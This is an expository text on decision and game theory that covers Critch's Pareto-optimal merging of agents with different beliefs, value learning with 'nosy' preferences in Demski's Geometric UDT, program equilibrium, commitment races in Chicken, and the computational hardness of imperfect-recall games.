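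Critch's main theorem describes how such an agent acts as it makes observations. His examples are two nations, or a couple buying a household robot, who want a machine to act for both of them. At each step, a Pareto-optimal machine uses each player's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that player. It weights each estimate by the player's original weight times the probability that the player's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. When the machine learns that it is in world 1, equal weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so Ann's interests count four times as much as Bob's. If the players have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed, so Critch recovers Harsanyi's formula as a special case.

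In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives Alice the cake on red and Bob the cake on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would each get from sharing. A robot that kept its weights fixed and maximised the weighted sum of their utilities after looking couldn't do this. If Alice's weight were below one third, it would give Bob the cake whatever it saw, and if her weight were above two thirds, it would give Alice the cake. Between those values it would always split the cake. Critch also checks the ties at one third and two thirds, and shows that every such robot leaves at least one of the two worse off than dividing the cake by tint does.

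An updateless merged agent doesn't need to change its weights. It chooses the policy with the highest aU + bV at the start, and that policy already favours Ann in world 1. The changing weights describe the same behaviour one observation at a time, much as updating does for a single agent in a single-world problem. But this description fails when predictors or copies are involved. Critch assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, which he says is inappropriate for a machine that others may copy or simulate. In counterfactual mugging, fixed weights on whole policies still work as long as the predictor doesn't react to the merger's coin. The step-by-step rule fails because it evaluates actions only in the world the agent has observed.

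### Losing influence by predicting badly

Demski compares Critch's result to futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposed system of government, in which people vote on values and bet on beliefs. Under futarchy, someone who loses a bet loses money but keeps an equal say in the government's goals, whereas in Critch's version people in effect bet their share of the vote. A reader asked whether someone with unusual preferences and crazy beliefs would eventually have those preferences ignored. Demski said yes, and that this might be too harsh. One reason he suggested for leniency is that people who get no cooperation from the system have no reason to cooperate with it.

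How harsh the result is depends on what people want. If Ann and Bob value a share s of cake at √s, Bob still gets about 6% of the cake in world 1 and Ann gets 94%, because the first slices are worth so much to him. In world 2 their shares are reversed. Each expects a utility of 0.82 by their own beliefs, compared with 0.71 from an even split.

The economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) object to such bargains for a different reason in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, which is that society need not endorse a unanimous choice that rests on contradictory beliefs. Their example is two men who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Gilboa and colleagues call this agreement "spurious unanimity", since it exists only because the men's conflicting beliefs about who will win cancel out their conflicting preferences about who should win.

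In the cake example with square-root utilities, the bet gives Ann and Bob a combined utility of 1.21 in each world, whereas splitting the cakes gives them 1.41 in each. An outsider who weights the two equally will therefore prefer the split, whatever probability they assign to world 1. Only Ann and Bob expect to gain from the bet, and they can't both be right about the odds.

Gilboa and colleagues show that society can average people's probabilities and utilities separately if it must follow unanimous preferences only when people's beliefs agree. Ann and Bob's successor would then give each world a probability of one half and split both cakes. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a weaker restriction. Everyone must prefer the change, and there must be some belief that would lead everyone to prefer it if they all held it. The bet fails this test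 when Ann and Bob value cake in proportion to its size, because Ann prefers the bet to an even split only if she thinks world 1 is more likely than not, and Bob only if he thinks it is less likely.

Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because each has different private information. Suppose a bridge collapses only if both of its supports fail. Ann knows that the left support has failed, Bob knows that the right one has, and each thinks the other support is 90% likely to be sound. They agree that the bridge is probably safe, but their combined information implies that it will collapse. Critch avoids simple cases like this by assuming that the players know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own. If Bob hears that Ann is only 90% sure the bridge is safe, he can infer that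 the left support has failed, because she would have been certain if it were sound.

Whether these objections apply to combined outcomes depends on what Ann's 0.8 means. If it is a belief, she or Bob is probably making a mistake, and a merger that builds in the bet makes the mistake permanent. If it is a caring measure, she cares four times as much about cake in world 1 as in world 2, and the bet is an ordinary trade between people with different tastes. Their utility functions, U and V, are the same under either interpretation, so a merger that uses only these functions can't take the difference into account.

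### Learning which values are right

Critch proves his theorem by imagining a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and whose utility function is correct. The weights a and b are then the prior probabilities of the two possibilities. He calls this fact fictional, but suggests that a person who roughly follows such a policy might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

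For an agent that is meant to learn its values, the hidden fact is real. Its prior over value systems is a weighted sum of utility functions, like the merger of Ann and Bob. In Demski's later post *Geometric UDT*, the designers of a powerful AI system are sure that people value either rainbows or puppies, and think both equally likely. Filling the universe with the right thing is worth 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies. The system will soon find out which of the two people value. An updateless system that compares its policies in advance expects 50 from always making rainbows, 45 from always making puppies, and 95 from making whichever people turn out to value, so it learns people's values without ever updating.

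This works because each utility function depends only on what happens in the world where it is the right one. In their 2018 exchange, Demski asked Slepnev about utility functions that also depend on what happens in worlds where a different one is right. Demski had discussed this problem with Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and called it "nosy neighbors". In his example, vegetarianism is right in one world and eating meat is right in another. A vegetarian utility function is nosy if it depends on how much meat people eat in both worlds, rather than only in the first.

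Slepnev thought nosy preferences were irrational and not worth modelling. He compared having them to being grateful to Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, and concluding that eating cows would be wrong even if Zeus had revealed that they had none. Appel replied that such preferences didn't seem so irrational. Someone who looks at a mathematical universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good might well hope that a cosmic ray flips the sign of an agent's utility function there. Slepnev then replaced Zeus with HAL, a computer that might have a glitch. If HAL had wrongly reported that cows feel nothing, eating them would still be wrong. Slepnev considered this reasoning valid, but said it needs only two worlds and some unreliable evidence about which one is actual, and doesn't require nosy preferences.

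HAL's glitch doesn't cover Appel's case, in which nobody is mistaken about the facts. If the worlds differ in whether cows have feelings, it would be strange if vegetarian values didn't depend on that. But if the worlds differ only in what people happen to value, nosy preferences are common, since most people who oppose torture also oppose it in societies that approve of it. Slepnev wasn't convinced. He mentioned his new result on how an updateless agent can learn values without this problem, and in a later comment still asked for a scenario in which it makes sense to value paperclips "even in the world where I value staples".

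*Geometric UDT* tries to explain how a utility function can depend on events in other worlds. A utility function normally scores a world by what is in it, but a world can contain facts about other worlds. For example, someone in it might run a detailed simulation of what the system would have done had people valued rainbows. Mathematics may also contain good descriptions of both worlds, so values that count mathematical structures resembling puppies are nosy, meaning that they take other worlds into account. Joint consequences can have the same effect. If Omega creates or destroys puppies in the puppy world depending on what the system would have done in the rainbow world, then the system's behavior in the rainbow world matters even under values that concern only the puppy world.

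### Does nosiness cost influence?

Demski suggested that the problem might be self-limiting. A set of values that puts some of its caring measure on other worlds would have less left for its own, so nosiness would behave like probability. We can test this with the vegetarian example, in which the agent serves either vegetables or meat in each world. The table shows how much each set of values gains, weighted by the prior, if the agent serves the food those values prefer in the vegetarian world and in the meat world.

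| | Vegetarian values | Meat-eating values | Served in the vegetarian world | Served in the meat world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is nosy | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | Vegetables | Meat |
| Vegetarians add concern for the other world | 10 and 12 | 0 and 10 | Vegetables | Vegetables |
| The same, with their total cut to 10 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 0 and 10 | Vegetables | Meat |
| Both are nosy, with totals of 10 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | Meat | Vegetables |

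In the second row, the agent serves vegetables in both worlds, so nosiness benefits the vegetarian values. Cutting their total to 10 makes the agent serve meat in the meat world again. In the last row, nosiness reduces their influence in the vegetarian world, and the agent serves meat there. It serves vegetables in the meat world instead, which counts for more under the vegetarian values.

A set of values can win both worlds only if it outweighs its rival in each, so it must also have the larger total. If the totals are equal, neither side can win both. Demski's suggestion is therefore correct if each set of values has the same total amount of caring to distribute, but the theory doesn't require this. Multiplying all of one side's numbers by ten doesn't change its preferences, just as doubling Ann's utilities didn't change hers. Relative utilitarianism is an extra rule that somebody would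 have to choose. It would equalise the totals here because the difference in utility between the best and worst policies for a set of values is exactly its total.

Keeping each side's total from growing doesn't stop the system from making rainbows when it knows that people value puppies. Suppose the rainbow and puppy values in Demski's example each give equal weight to both worlds. With no limit on the totals, the expected value is 100 for always making rainbows, 90 for always making puppies, and 95 for making what people value in each world. If each side instead divides its original total between the two worlds, all three numbers halve, so always making rainbows still has the highest expected value.

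Appel described the general problem for anyone who builds such a system. The agent's actions in our world maximise a sum over all the value systems in its prior, each weighted by how much our world matters under it. If many of these value systems are nosy, values that the evidence has ruled out will still affect what the agent does here.

### Bargaining between value systems

One response is to give nosy value systems a prior probability of zero. *Geometric UDT* rejects this because human values may be nosy, and proposes that the value systems bargain instead. The fallback is the policy an updating agent would follow, which guarantees each value system something in the world where it is right. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the value systems' gains over this fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

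With nosy rainbow and puppy values, the fallback gives the rainbow values 100 and the puppy values 90. Always making rainbows would give them 200 and 0, which is worse than the fallback for the puppy values, so it is not an acceptable bargain. No other policy is better for both sides, so the system makes what people value. Bargaining matters more if the worlds offer different opportunities. If each world were twice as good for making what the other side values, making puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world would double each side's total.

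The resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, so it maximises expected utility under some prior. The post calls this prior "fair" and acknowledges that it isn't the designers' honest prior. The agent finds the fair prior by bargaining, as we would expect from Taylor's objection.

A commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct in this example. If neither value system depends on which world it is in, there is no point finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this is right if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies is the best description of what people want. If people instead have definite values that they are unsure about, he argued, bargaining is better by those values, whichever they are. This is true compared with updating, which is the fallback, but not compared with always making rainbows, which gives the rainbow values 200 if they turn out to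 be the right ones. The case for bargaining has to be that it avoids a disaster if people value puppies. An ordinary weighted sum leaves out this reason for caution about values.

According to the post, the method also fails if two value systems are exact opposites. Any change that helps one hurts the other, so they can't both gain and the product can't rise above zero. If every value system in the prior has an opposite, as may happen when a machine learning method includes a very broad range of them, no policy is better than another for all of them. Demski suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition" of value systems, chosen so that it very probably includes the human ones.

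## Agents with different utilities

If Ann and Bob don't merge, Ann ranks combined outcomes by U and Bob ranks them by V, and what happens in each world may depend on both of their policies. When U and V are the same function, the best pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, so neither agent has a reason to abandon it. When U and V differ, there may be no pair that is best for both. Even if both agents prefer one pair to another, each may gain by abandoning the preferred pair.

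### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, whatever she does. Her expected utility is then 2p if she cooperates and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to it.

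Now suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program, and the program knows this. It can't hold p fixed while it considers different answers, because the other copy will give the same answer. An updateless agent compares returning "cooperate", which gives both copies 2, with returning "defect", which gives both 1, so it cooperates. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, it does so without caring what the other copy gets. Both copies prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and their preferences conflict only over outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, which can't occur.

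This changes if the copies are numbered, as in Wei Dai's coordination problem, because copy 1's policy can then differ from copy 2's. For example, a single program can defect as copy 1 and cooperate as copy 2. A program that hasn't read its number still cooperates, because that policy gives it an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But a selfish copy 1 that ranks the policies after reading its number prefers that policy, which gives it 3.

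The other player may also be similar to the agent without being a copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should still cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the chance of a match is above 3/4.

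The arithmetic is easy given the 80%, but it is harder to work out what the other program would return if the agent's own program returned "cooperate". If the two programs are copies, the answer follows logically, since one program can't give two answers to the same input. If the opponent reads the agent's answer and sometimes reverses it, the answer follows from the opponent's description. But two programs that don't refer to each other may give similar answers only because similar people wrote them. Assuming that one of them cooperates then has no definite consequence for the other. Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory theory would have to explain how such an assumption affects every other algorithm, and that nobody has such a theory. Even an exact copy is hard to recognise if someone has rewritten it in another programming language.

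Players with a common interest often don't need such a theory, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stranger who expects the other player to cooperate gains by defecting.

### Where decision theory might end

Slepnev concludes in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that the Prisoner's Dilemma lies outside decision theory. He thinks decision theory covers problems in which nobody has an incentive to cheat, and that reducing the rest of game theory to it would be like going back from Einstein to Newton. He is slightly worried that this excludes even a perfectly symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, but prefers to leave that case to a future theory of bargaining.

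Slepnev's extension to groups that can jointly secure each member's best result covers the *stag hunt*. Two hunters each get 3 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Even if each hunter cares only about his own payoff, hunting the stag together gives each of them the most he can get. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, but Slepnev's rule excludes it. The extension doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the most a player can get there is 3 and the two players can't both get it.

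Demski was more hopeful about a single theory for both kinds of problem. He pointed to *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program would probably do, even if that program consults the same oracle. Agents that share such an oracle can reason about each other in the same way as they reason about the rest of their environment. If each agent maximises its expected utility, they play a Nash equilibrium, so part of game theory follows from individual rationality. A game with several equilibria has several consistent sets of oracle answers, and a *cooperative oracle* gives answers that lead to one of the better equilibria.

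This would get both hunters to choose the stag, but it wouldn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Slepnev said that to do better there, the oracle would need a "will of its own" that pulled the players towards Pareto-optimal outcomes, which he regarded as imposing a solution from above. He expected research on such games to produce many different solutions and no single best one. Demski also thought this quite possible, though he had recently become more optimistic.

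*Infra-Bayesian haggling* objects to a related feature of earlier approaches, which is that all the agents must somehow settle on the same solution out of an enormous number. Its agents are designed to learn even when none of their hypotheses is exactly true. They play the same game repeatedly and in effect haggle. With two players, this typically leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, but players who meet only once can't use this method.

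### Almost the same aims

Agents with nearly identical aims can do much worse than agents with a common interest. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as its worse part. The public cares only about the quality of the service. Each agent's utility is that quality plus a bonus. The bonus is 4 if the agent chose the lower number, 2 if both chose the same number, and 0 if the agent chose the higher number.

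| Choices | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility | Quality of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 and 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 and 6 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If both agents choose the same number above 0, an agent that lowers its number by 1 loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus. If their numbers differ, the agent with the higher number does better by undercutting the other, or by matching it if the other chose 0. So the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which is the worst result for the public and much worse for the agents than both choosing 7. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms based only on their own agent's utility would end up at this equilibrium.

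With a bonus of 4, both agents still choose 0 if quality runs from 0 to 700 instead of 0 to 7, even though each agent's utility is then within 4 points of the public's on a scale of 700. The result depends on the size of the bonus relative to one step. If the bonus for the lower number were 1 instead of 4, with half a point each for a tie, an agent who went one lower than a tie would lose 1 point of quality and gain only 0.5 from the bonus. Every tie would then be an equilibrium, including both choosing 7.

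Without the bonus, this is a common-interest problem, and an agent can aim for 7 without knowing much about its partner. Two copies of one program would still choose 7 with the bonus, because they can only tie and 7 is the best tie. Two different programs need some other reason to trust each other.

### Programs that read each other

One possible reason is that they can read each other's code. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game. In the 2026 interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld explains what such programs can achieve, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either takes 1 or gives the other player 3.

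The simplest successful program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Several people discovered this independently from the 1980s onwards. The equilibrium is fragile, because an extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. Players who can't agree on the exact text in advance are unlikely to benefit.

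Later programs depend on what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. One kind searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. When the opponent is an exact copy, the proof is trivial, and rearranging the copy's code makes it only slightly longer. Another kind, often called FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots will each find this proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

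Oesterheld's own program uses simulation. With a small probability ε, it cooperates regardless of its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies its action. When two such programs play each other, each simulation can start another, but each also has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain stops after about 1/ε steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it.

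We can check that this is an equilibrium. If an opponent cooperates with probability c, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the opponent's expected payoff is

3 × (ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c).

This increases with c as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε at 1%, an opponent that always cooperates gets 3, and one that always defects gets 1.03.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and new simulations start faster than old ones finish. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solve this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers, so they all stop at the same point. Their results are much neater when the players share a public source of random numbers than when each has only a private one.

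These programs also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although defecting against it would earn 4 instead of 3. Filan finds this wasteful. Oesterheld answers that the unconditional cooperator may be part of a test, in which the other player chose at random between it and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. This is a good reason for caution against someone who has studied program games, but a weaker one against a beginner.

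A program in such a game is a policy whose observation is the opponent's code, so it resembles an updateless agent's choice. But the theory assumes that each player can read the other's code and that the code shown is the code that will run. Oesterheld thinks people who delegate decisions to AI systems might disclose their code to make cooperation possible, while firms that trade against each other have good reason to keep theirs secret. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that program equilibrium assumes the people who submit the programs are rational, and that it doesn't explain how an agent should reason when nobody has chosen a suitable program for it.

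Reading code also makes too many outcomes stable. In the same game, one player could submit a program that always cooperates and the other a program that cooperates only 60% of the time, with each program set to defect if the other player submits anything else. The first player gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so neither gains by switching programs. A *folk theorem* says that almost any division can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. Transparent programs can prevent cheating, but the players still have to settle on one of these divisions.

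### Which equilibrium?

Slepnev devised a game in 2011 that shows how awkward this choice can be. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, so the rules don't favour an even split over any other.

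The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works but knows that it predicts well, so he writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, which brings it $1, because any other number would bring it less. The human gets $9 because he knows the agent can predict him. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can leave an agent worse off.

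The agent might instead follow a policy of refusing any split that gives it less than half. This would work against people who understood the policy and wrote 5 because of it. If a share s of people do this and the rest write 9 regardless, the policy earns an average of 5s dollars, compared with $1 for giving in to everyone, so refusing is better if s is above one fifth. Whether the agent should refuse therefore depends on its prior about people. Refusing costs it a dollar against the human in the story, who writes 9 without examining its policy.

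Slepnev's *Agent Simulates Predictor* problem, also from 2011, has a similar structure. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which is like Transparent Newcomb except that the box that may hold $1 million is closed. The other box holds $1,000. An updateless agent normally takes only the closed box, because its decision also determines the prediction. In Slepnev's variant, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms. If the agent runs the simulation and treats the closed box's contents as settled, it takes both boxes to gain an extra $1,000. The predictor can work this out, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have got the $1 million.

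The problem also arises for agents that rely on proofs. *Agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a version in which the agent can prove that taking one box yields nothing, but can't prove that it yields $1 million. The discussion treats this one-sided proof as worrying, although one could argue that taking both boxes is right because the agent's proof system doesn't establish that the predictor's proof system is consistent.

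In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski connects this problem with uncertainty about mathematics and with the difficulty of choosing between equilibria. The agent learns what the predictor will do by thinking rather than observing, yet it would have done better to choose its policy first. Thinking about what another player will do in a game has the same drawback, but without it the agent can't tell which equilibrium the two of them are in.

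According to Demski, most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium involve learning over many rounds, real or imagined. FairBot relies on logic, but Demski shows that the method for working out what such programs do resembles a repeated game, in which FairBot cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever. With repetition, the folk theorem applies again, and it allows many bad equilibria. Yoav Shoham and colleagues had discussed another puzzle that repetition raises: agents that learn to play a one-off game by repeating it have a reason to exploit the repetition.

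An updateless agent avoids the difficulty when it coordinates with itself, because all its choices follow from one prior, but two agents may have different priors. Demski compares this with moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. If everyone also sets aside what they have learned about each other, they have little reason to think they are choosing from behind the same veil. He suggests that agents might instead learn which information to ignore, which could make their veils more alike, but he has not worked this idea out.

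Slepnev replied that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because the best way to play depends on who else is playing. A commenter supported this by arguing that if a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, no single strategy is best against all of them.

### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The agent should commit to driving straight against an opponent who learns its policy and chooses the best response. The opponent then swerves, and the agent gets 3. Demski says that an updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game. If both agents want this, each tries to settle its policy before learning how the other will respond, in what he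 calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Others call this a *commitment race*. Suppose each agent assigns probability d to the other being undecided and ready to give way to an early commitment, and 1 − d to the other having already committed. Committing gets 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it is worth 3d. Waiting gets 2 in the first case, assuming both then swerve, and 1 in the second, so it is worth 2d + (1 − d) = d + 1. Committing is better if d is above one half. If both agents start with d = 0.8, each expects 2.4 from committing and 1.8 from waiting, so both commit and get 0, although each chose the best policy by its own prior.

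One commenter on Demski's post hoped that an updateless agent could discourage such tactics by crashing into anyone who had deliberately made himself stubborn. A clever opponent who foresaw the crash would have no reason to become stubborn. Another commenter asked the first to imagine playing against his own formal version of the agent, which could simulate him in its proofs. The first commenter agreed that he would drive straight and the agent would swerve, so the weaker reasoner would win, as in the number game.

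Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, argues that updatelessness doesn't remove the pressure to commit. An agent can avoid a crash by letting its action depend on what the other agent does, but this allows the other agent to manipulate it. Committing regardless prevents the manipulation but risks a crash. The same trade-off applies to using whatever the agent could work out about its opponent by thinking longer. Soto says no general rule determines which information to use, so each agent has to decide from its prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

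Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to propose that an agent should choose its algorithm's output rather than a single physical act, replied that this misdescribes updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning something could hurt it only if another agent set out to punish it for knowing, and that other agent should end up worse off for doing so.

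Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely and that describing it as afraid was a caricature, but he argued that its prior still has to determine how its actions will depend on what it learns. Yudkowsky's reply works for a single agent whose prior describes its situation well. It doesn't solve the problem for the two drivers with d = 0.8, who are not avoiding information. They could watch each other all the way and still crash, because each has decided in advance not to react.

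Greater intelligence may not help either. A capable enough agent can easily beat a human at Go, but Soto compares reaching a good agreement to beating a copy of oneself, which improves at the same rate. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to claim a larger share. *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* makes a similar distinction between collective action problems, where the agents prefer the same outcome and only need the means to reach it, and bargaining problems, which the agents create for each other. Better technology helps with the first kind but does not obviously resolve the second.

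A reader of Soto's argument suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it wouldn't commit early to keep from working out what its opponent will do. Soto answered that other agents might not follow this rule and could exploit those that did. The reader accepted that his rule gives up some potential gains. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, an agent that follows the rule simulates the predictor, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, unless it can bind itself before it starts calculating.

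## How hard it is to find the best policy

Even an agent with no rivals may be unable to find its best policy in a reasonable time. Suppose it can make 20 observations and has two possible actions for each. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. In a single-world problem, it can decide what to do on each observation separately, so it only has to evaluate 20 × 2 = 40 actions. One more observation doubles the number of policies but adds only two actions to evaluate.

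The agent can lose this shortcut if the problem has joint consequences or if the agent's utility isn't separable. These are different sources of difficulty, and the main formal results concern only joint consequences.

### Working backwards

An agent that acts several times can often use *backward induction*, which means settling its last choices first. Suppose the walker with the umbrella can look out of the window before he leaves, but looking lowers his utility by 1. He first works out what he would do at the door.

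| At the door | Take the umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| He hasn't looked | 5 | 4 |
| He has seen rain | 4 | −1 |
| He has seen that it is dry | 4 | 9 |

Looking is therefore worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6, and not looking is worth 5, so he looks. He has evaluated eight actions instead of the 16 policies that four choices with two options each make possible.

For each choice at the door, he needed to know what each action would lead to and how much that result would add to the total. He could work out both without knowing what he would do if the weather were different.

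With a non-separable utility, he may not know how much a result adds. Suppose a policy is worth 4 more to him if he carries the umbrella in both worlds or in neither. If he would take it in the rain, he should also take it when he sees that it is dry, for a total of 8 instead of 6. If he would leave it in the rain, he should also leave it when he sees that it is dry, for a total of 7 instead of 1. His best choice on seeing rain depends in the same way on what he would do in the dry, so he can't settle either choice first. He has to compare whole policies, and the best is to take the umbrella without looking, which is worth 9.

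With joint consequences, the walker may not know what an action leads to. Suppose he has his ordinary utility again, but a friend who can predict him gives him a present worth 4, whatever the weather, if he would make the same choice in both worlds. Every policy has the same total as before. When he sees that it is dry, he knows what the present is worth, but he can't tell whether he will get it until he knows what he would do in the rain.

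Forgetting can have the same effect. In the problem with the red and green buttons, the agent doesn't remember its first press when it makes the second. Pressing green the second time earns $10 if the first press was green and nothing if it was red, so backward induction has no best last press to start from.

In game theory, an agent has *perfect recall* if it never forgets anything it has observed or done. Many of the formal results are about agents that lack perfect recall, and we can apply them to perfect predictors by treating a prediction as an extra turn that the agent has forgotten. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar case, in which someone simulates an agent to check that it will be trustworthy. When the agent later acts in the real world, it doesn't have the information that the simulated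 version had.

### Classes of difficulty

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the required time or memory grows with the length of a problem's description. They usually replace "find the best policy" with a yes-or-no question, such as whether any policy is worth at least t. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
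| P | Questions that a computer can answer in *polynomial time*, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length |
| NP | Questions where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| PSPACE | Questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory |
| NEXP | Questions where a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long |
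| CLS | Searches for a point that small, continuous adjustments can't noticeably improve |

A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in the class. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it. It has been proved for NEXP-hard problems. These classifications describe the worst case, so many individual cases of a hard problem may be easy.

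### When the utility function is the difficulty

With three outcomes in each world, the full table for a general utility has 59,049 entries for ten worlds and about 3.5 billion for 20. A separable utility needs only 60 numbers for 20 worlds. If the table has no pattern, the agent has to look at every entry it can reach, because the last one might be the best. But this search takes no longer than reading the table, so the main obstacle is writing the table down.

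Most of the non-separable utilities discussed so far have short formulas, and a short formula doesn't guarantee a quick search. Suppose the mother with one treat can find herself in any of 20 worlds with different probabilities. She sees which world she is in, has no further coin to toss, and gives the treat to Ann or Ben. Her utility is highest if each child has exactly half a chance, so she has to divide the worlds into two groups with equal total probability. Deciding whether such a division exists is a standard NP-complete problem. (She can usually get close by going from the most probable world to the least and always favouring the child whose chance is smaller so far.)

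With other utility functions, partial success is worth nothing. Suppose an agent picks a or b in each world, and its utility is 1 if the whole list of choices meets a set of conditions, such as "a in world 3, or b in world 7, or a in world 12", and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether any list meets all the conditions is the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-complete. In both examples, the outcome in each world depends on a single choice, so the difficulty comes only from the utility function.

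### Forgetting and teamwork

The first major result on forgetting comes from Koller and Megiddo (1992), who studied *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For games with perfect recall, their algorithm finds the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. Deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, and it is harder still if both players have imperfect recall. The best strategy may also involve irrational probabilities, which can't be written exactly as fractions.

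Tewolde and colleagues show that a single agent with imperfect recall faces much the same difficulty. It is NP-hard to decide whether the agent has a policy, possibly a randomised one, whose expected utility before the game starts is at least a given value. This holds even if the agent never passes through the same observation twice in one play of the game, has two actions per observation, and the game tree is only four moves deep. With three actions per observation, the problem is already NP-hard when the tree is three moves deep.

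Finding the best policy is NP-hard if the agent can make the same observation twice, as the absent-minded driver can. This holds even when there is only one possible observation and the game tree is three moves deep. The driver's expected utility was 4p − 3p², a polynomial in the probability p of continuing. Tewolde and colleagues show how to turn any polynomial into such a game, so finding the best policy is at least as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial, which is a hard problem.

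Finding even an approximately optimal policy can be hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that Koller and Megiddo's proof also shows this. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy reaches a target payoff or every policy falls short of it by at least 0.1. They also prove that single-agent problems can be NP-hard without any chance events, so forgetting alone can make them hard.

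A team whose members share a goal but can't communicate resembles a single agent that forgets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that earlier work on bridge bidding relied on this equivalence. Each partner knows only their own cards, as if one player looked at one hand, forgot it, and then looked at the other.

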